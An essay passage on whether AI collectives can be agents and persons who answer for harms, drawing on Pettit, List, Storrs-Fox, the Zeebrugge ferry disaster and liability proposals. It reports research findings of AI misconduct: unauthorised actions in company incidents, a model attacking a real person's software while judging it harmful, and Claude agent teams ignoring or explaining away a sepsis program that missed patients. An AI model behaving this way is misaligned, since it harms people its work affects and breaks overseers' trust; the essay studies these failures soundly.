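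If agency depends on what we need for an explanation, it may also depend on who is explaining. A supplier who sees only the shop's orders has to treat the stock-keepers as one agent, while an engineer with a record of every message might not have to. But the collective surely doesn't stop being an agent when someone improves the records. List avoids this result because he treats indispensability only as evidence of agency, but then indispensability can't rule out a thermostat that meets the three conditions. Schwitzgebel adds that many philosophers think consciousness is reducible to brain states, but few of them conclude that it doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, being able to explain a group through its members wouldn't show that there was no group agent.

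Pauer-Studer's requirement excludes cats and bats, which List counts as agents, and presumably babies. It would also exclude some of the AI collectives that matter most, such as one that pursued a harmful goal with great skill but never asked whether the goal was worth pursuing. People would still have to stop such a collective, even though it would not be an agent in her full sense.

Pettit's restriction on evidence doesn't change the conditions, so it doesn't affect whether a thermostat meets them. It might also lead us to overlook a group that never deals with anyone. Four stock-keepers that moved kettles between the owner's warehouses, without ever writing to a supplier or a customer, could meet all three conditions and still give us none of the evidence that Pettit thinks we need for a group.

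## From group agent to group person

An agent can meet all three conditions and still not be morally responsible for what it does. If the robot at the table knocks a bottle to the floor, its owner can adjust the gripper, but demanding an apology would be pointless. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (Storrs-Fox, 2024) gives the example of a dog that dirties a carpet. The dog may annoy us, but most of us don't think it is guilty of anything, because it can't understand moral matters.

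Pettit reserves the word "person" for conversable agents. Others can ask such an agent what it thinks, rely on the answer, and complain if it acts differently. A group agent that people can hold to its word is a group person, whether or not it feels anything.

### What a person can do and the robot can't

In his 2014 paper on how to tell whether a group is an agent, Pettit writes that persons can not only form beliefs and act on them but also make up their minds by judgment. Someone who wonders whether there is tea in the tin can set out to answer that question by lifting the lid and looking, and conclude that there isn't any. The robot never sets out to answer a question; its beliefs simply follow its receptors.

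Persons can also regulate their attitudes. A person who remembers that she has twice thought her tea tin was full when it was empty can distrust her memory and check before she invites guests. Persons can also speak for themselves. She can tell her guests that there is tea and that she will make some, and they can rely on this and not bring their own.

### Reports, avowals and promises

Pettit explains commitment in terms of the excuses a speaker gives up. Suppose a café owner asks a woman whether her brother will sell his coffee machine, and she says that he intends to. If he then refuses, she can say that she misread him or that he has changed his mind, because she was only reporting his intention from what she had seen and heard.

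People occasionally report their own attitudes like this, as when someone notices how often she looks at houses in Portugal and says that she seems to want to move there. But if the woman owns the machine herself, she will normally say "I intend to sell it to you", which is an avowal. If she later refuses, she can say that she changed her mind, but not that she was misled about what she intended. If she says "I promise to sell it to you", she can't excuse a refusal by saying that she changed her mind, though she could still say that a fire had destroyed the machine.

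The seller can rule out having misread her own intention because she doesn't have to discover it the way she discovers her brother's. She can consider the reasons for selling, decide, and say what she has decided. She can also rule out a change of mind because she can hold herself to the sale even if somebody offers her more. Giving up both excuses makes her words more useful to the café owner. He knows that she would look unreliable if she backed out, so he has a better reason to stop searching for another machine.

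Beliefs work a little differently, because a person can avow a belief but can't sensibly promise to keep it. Promising to go on believing that a machine works, whatever a repairman finds, would mean promising to ignore the evidence.

### How a group keeps its word

A human group gains these abilities through people who speak for it and members who keep the commitments those people make. Suppose a furniture company authorises its sales manager to take orders, and she promises a school 200 chairs by September. Carpenters who have never met her build the chairs, and a driver works a Saturday to deliver them. None of them made the promise, but they treat it as binding on the company. If they didn't, the manager's promises would only be predictions of what the workers would probably do.

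A company that authorises someone to settle its intentions can't say afterwards that she was misled about them. It can, however, deny that a clerk who promised chairs to a stranger in a pub had that authority. Outsiders therefore need some way to find out who can speak for a group.

In Hobbes's account, a group has a single spokesperson, who is also its ruler, but most organisations have several spokespeople. If two of them promise the same timber to different buyers, the company can't keep both promises. Someone has to notice the conflict and resolve it, so a group that others can rely on to keep its word must regulate its attitudes as well as voice them. A group can also make up its mind by judgment, as when a board asks whether a factory is safe, sends an inspector, and acts on the findings.

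List argues that a company's conversability depends on whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, however it manages this. This is his answer to the objection that the company's people do all the real talking and judging, so its conversability is only borrowed. He thinks conversability, like agency, can exist in different kinds of hardware.

In 2023 Pettit included the capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency itself. This choice may seldom matter for human groups, since nearly all the ones we recognise as agents make contracts. It matters more for AI collectives, which can pursue goals without committing themselves to anything.

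### The ferry company

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed had gone to the bridge. The captain had no warning light for the doors, and the company had dismissed its captains' requests for one. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Yet as List recounts, after complicated proceedings nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

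Pettit used this case in 2007 to argue that a company can be responsible in its own right. On his account, an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a choice between options that differ in value, so that it can do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge those options.
3. It has enough control to choose on the basis of its judgment.

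The ferry company seems to meet all the conditions for blame. It could choose whether to fit warning lights, it had letters from its captains, and it had the money and authority to change its procedures. Its failure to use these abilities well is a reason to blame it rather than excuse it. The dog on the carpet, by contrast, is exempt from blame because it can't make the relevant judgments.

If we don't hold the company itself responsible, the ferry disaster leaves a responsibility gap. List, adapting a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, says such a gap occurs when an agent that we don't treat as responsible does something, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

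Wanting to fill a gap in responsibility doesn't show that there is an agent who can be held responsible. List points out that a hurricane may cause terrible damage for which few people are to blame, but this doesn't make the hurricane guilty. The case for holding the ferry company responsible rests on what it could judge and control.

Blaming a company does not excuse its members. List thinks members share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. But he sees no reason why their shares should always add up to the total responsibility the harm seems to call for.

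### List's proposal for AI systems

List thinks that AI systems will create similar gaps. An autonomous system may do serious harm even when its operators, owners, manufacturers and regulators have all taken proper care. Fourie observes that when OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which their systems took unauthorised actions, nobody attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests.

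List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible for what the system does. The conditions for the system itself to be fit are much the same as Pettit's. It should also be backed by assets or insurance so that victims are compensated. If a system can't meet this standard but people still want to use it, List suggests strict liability, under which its owner or operator pays for any harm even if they weren't at fault.

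*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, rejects both parts of the proposal. The critic argues that demanding moral AI would mean forgoing too much benefit. Doctors already injure and misdiagnose many patients, so a medical AI that did better could save lives without being a moral agent. Regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

Strict liability strikes the critic as unfair, because it would make someone fully liable even though the argument for a gap began from the claim that no human was fully responsible. In a company, some people have at least agreed to take on that liability. With an AI system that keeps changing after its release, neither the programmer nor the hospital that bought it is an obvious choice. If the developer's company should pay, that is ordinary corporate responsibility, and the law needs no special rule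 for AI. The critic suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

The critic's claim in this reply that AI that can reason is largely conceptual is out of date, since current language models can discuss the ethics of a decision at length. The harder question is whether they act accordingly. The objection about fairness is better, although strict liability doesn't have to express blame. An owner who profits from a system may be the right person to bear its costs even if she did nothing wrong.

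No-fault insurance would compensate the victims, but compensation does not ensure that anyone prevents further harm. A fund could have paid the families of the ferry's passengers without anyone fitting a warning light. The critic would have to answer that regulators can order the lights, which may be enough where regulators can see what is going on.

The law can also assign liability without requiring moral agency. One of List's reviewers pointed out that courts judge negligence by an objective standard of conduct and can hold an employer liable for what an employee does on the job. If the third worker in the shop sold kettles that any careful shopkeeper would have known were faulty, a court could hold the owner liable regardless of what the worker understood.

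### Promises from language models

Pettit held in 2014 that no robot could even approximate the capacities that make an agent conversable. Language models now easily produce the speech of a conversable agent, but a promise that the third worker writes is the collective's promise only if the collective acts on it.

Suppose the third worker has promised a café 30 kettles by Friday, and on Thursday the shop has only 20 left. If the worker merely tells the café to expect 20, it has treated its promise as a forecast, which can simply be revised when it turns out to be wrong. To treat it as a promise, the collective has to try to supply all 30, for example by buying ten more from a rival at a loss. An auditor could also have another customer offer double the price for every kettle in stock, since a promise should survive a better offer, and replace the third worker on Wednesday to see whether its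 successor keeps the promise.

Avowals are harder to check, because a worker that tells a supplier what the shop intends might be guessing from past orders, which would make its statement a report. The statement comes closer to an avowal if the worker has the authority to settle the plan and the others then follow what it said.

Even a single model may not act on the judgments it states. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack on a real person's software project harmful when asked separately, yet attacked no less often when told that its target was real. In Pettit's terms, the model could make the judgment, but the judgment did not control its choice. People also do things they know to be wrong, and we blame them because we think they could have held back. For an AI collective,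 an auditor would have to find out whether anything in it could have stopped it from acting.

It may also be unclear who speaks for the collective. All four stock-keepers can write emails that say "we". If the second worker promises to buy 60 kettles from one supplier while the planner promises the same order to another, the shop can't honour both without exceeding its maximum. The owner could let only the planner make promises, or let every worker make them after checking the shared memory for conflicts. She would also have to tell suppliers which rule she had chosen. Otherwise they couldn't know whether a worker's "we promise" committed the collective, the owner, or no one.

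When a company breaks its word, others can fine it, sue it, or stop dealing with it. The stock-keepers, however, have no money of their own. A 2017 report to the European Parliament, which List quotes, recommended exploring a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for "making good any damage they may cause". A collective with that status would need funds or insurance. Otherwise, the owner could shut it down, start an identical one with an empty memory, and leave the café without compensation.

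A fine might even influence the collective. If the money came out of its stock budget, it would have more trouble keeping 40 kettles on the shelf, and it might deal with customers more carefully if it could connect the fine with the broken promise. Retraining the models would probably work better, but then the developer would be correcting the collective, much as one adjusts the robot's gripper, without making it answer for anything.

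### Teams that leave safety to somebody else

On the ferry, several people each assumed that the doors were someone else's job, and teams of language models seem to have a similar weakness. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents on 12 tasks but were less aligned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then investigated why.

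In one experiment, each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The team had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders couldn't message one another. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Missing a case would be fatal, treating a patient cost $4,000, and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000. No program could do both, because the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, so each team had to choose how to balance lives against money.

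Teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of cases than a single Mythos Preview agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

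Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the records of each run. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and less often discovered that it was missing patients. Teams that discovered this were also more likely than single agents to ignore it, explain it away, or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to about 4 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

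Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Neither did having coders review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Having the manager make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what a safe program had to do. In a separate test on consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents with an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent did.

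Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work can also do harm. The coders were therefore not simply careless. The team had lacked a member whose job was to check whether the whole program was safe and who could act on the answer, and the safety lead filled that role. This gave the team some of the judgment and control that, in Pettit's terms, a responsible agent needs. The same models behaved differently when organised differently, so a team's neglect of safety doesn't show that it is incapable of doing better.

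But a safety lead doesn't make a team answerable. Nobody outside the team could demand an explanation from it or hold it to a promise. If the lead made all the important decisions, the lead might be the responsible agent rather than the team, if anything in the team was. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also used the single agent's choices as their standard, even though a single agent too had to sacrifice either safety or savings.

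### Human members

Storrs-Fox has a different reason to doubt that such a team could be culpable. He notes that many recent writers deny that AI systems can grasp moral matters, at least for now. A company can grasp them through its human members, who may admit that it cut corners and then hire better safety inspectors. He expects future companies to be mixed groups, in which AI agents work alongside people as engineers, managers and inspectors.

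A mixed group isn't culpable for everything it does just because it has a few human members. Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action, so people must play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. Suppose the shop's owner joins the stock-keepers as a member and reviews each contract. The group may be culpable if it sells kettles that she knows are dangerous, but it probably isn't if it makes the sale while she is at sea. If she approves 500 contracts a day without reading them, it is hard to say whether her moral grasp could have made a difference. Storrs-Fox leaves the question of which roles people must fill for later work.

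Storrs-Fox considers the reply that we could just blame the human members as a group. He points out that the left-handed employees of a company don't form a group agent, because they coordinate only as part of the whole company. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI agents wouldn't, by itself, make the left-handed employees a group agent. So the mixed group of humans and AI agents may be the only group agent to blame. He concludes that, as far as possible, we should often require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups.

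His argument depends on the claim that AI systems have no moral understanding of their own. That claim is less obvious now that a model can explain why an attack would be wrong, but a model that attacks anyway is weak evidence against it.

### The case for holding only humans responsible

Others would go further and say that only humans should ever answer for what an AI collective does. There are good reasons for this view. People built the stock-keepers, put them to work and keep the profits. The owner may not have been able to predict what they would do, but she chose to run a system she couldn't predict. Even List doesn't think unpredictability is enough to excuse her.

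Blame is also supposed to affect whoever receives it. The owner may lose sleep over a café that her shop has ruined, and check the next large order herself. The collective can write a moving apology in seconds, but we have no good reason to think that it regrets anything. If it could take some of the blame, she would have an excuse and less reason to supervise it. List shares the worry that companies will escape liability by saying that "the algorithm did it", which is one reason he wants legal representatives and insurance. Someone who thinks only humans should be held responsible would say it is safer never to allow that excuse.

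But blame may then fall on whichever human is nearest. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a fatal 2018 accident involving a self-driving Uber car. The safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim and brake. Robert Sparrow raised a similar problem about autonomous weapons, in a passage that List quotes. If we insist on blaming the officer who orders their use, we will sometimes hold the officer entirely responsible for actions the officer had no control over.

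A defender can reply that we should blame people higher up, such as those who decided how much one driver could be expected to watch. This is often right. But if responsibility is spread thinly over dozens of engineers and managers, the natural place to look next is the company, which is not a human being. Anyone who insists that only individual humans can be responsible must accept that nobody was adequately to blame for what happened to the ferry. Hakli and Mäkelä deny that companies are moral agents, so their position is at least consistent.

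A more moderate view would hold companies and other human organisations responsible for AI collectives, but would not hold the collectives themselves responsible. This seems the best policy for the collectives we have now. Their promises may not bind them, they own nothing, and the people who run them can usually be found. If the stock-keepers let down the café while the owner is at sea, the café should be able to claim against her or her company, and ask why she left them for a month with nobody to check their promises. The policy would be harder to defend for a collective that reliably kept its word, had funds to pay for its mistakes, and changed its conduct when people complained. Such a collective would do much of what Pettit asks of a company, and we would need a reason other than its lack of human members to refuse to hold it responsible too.
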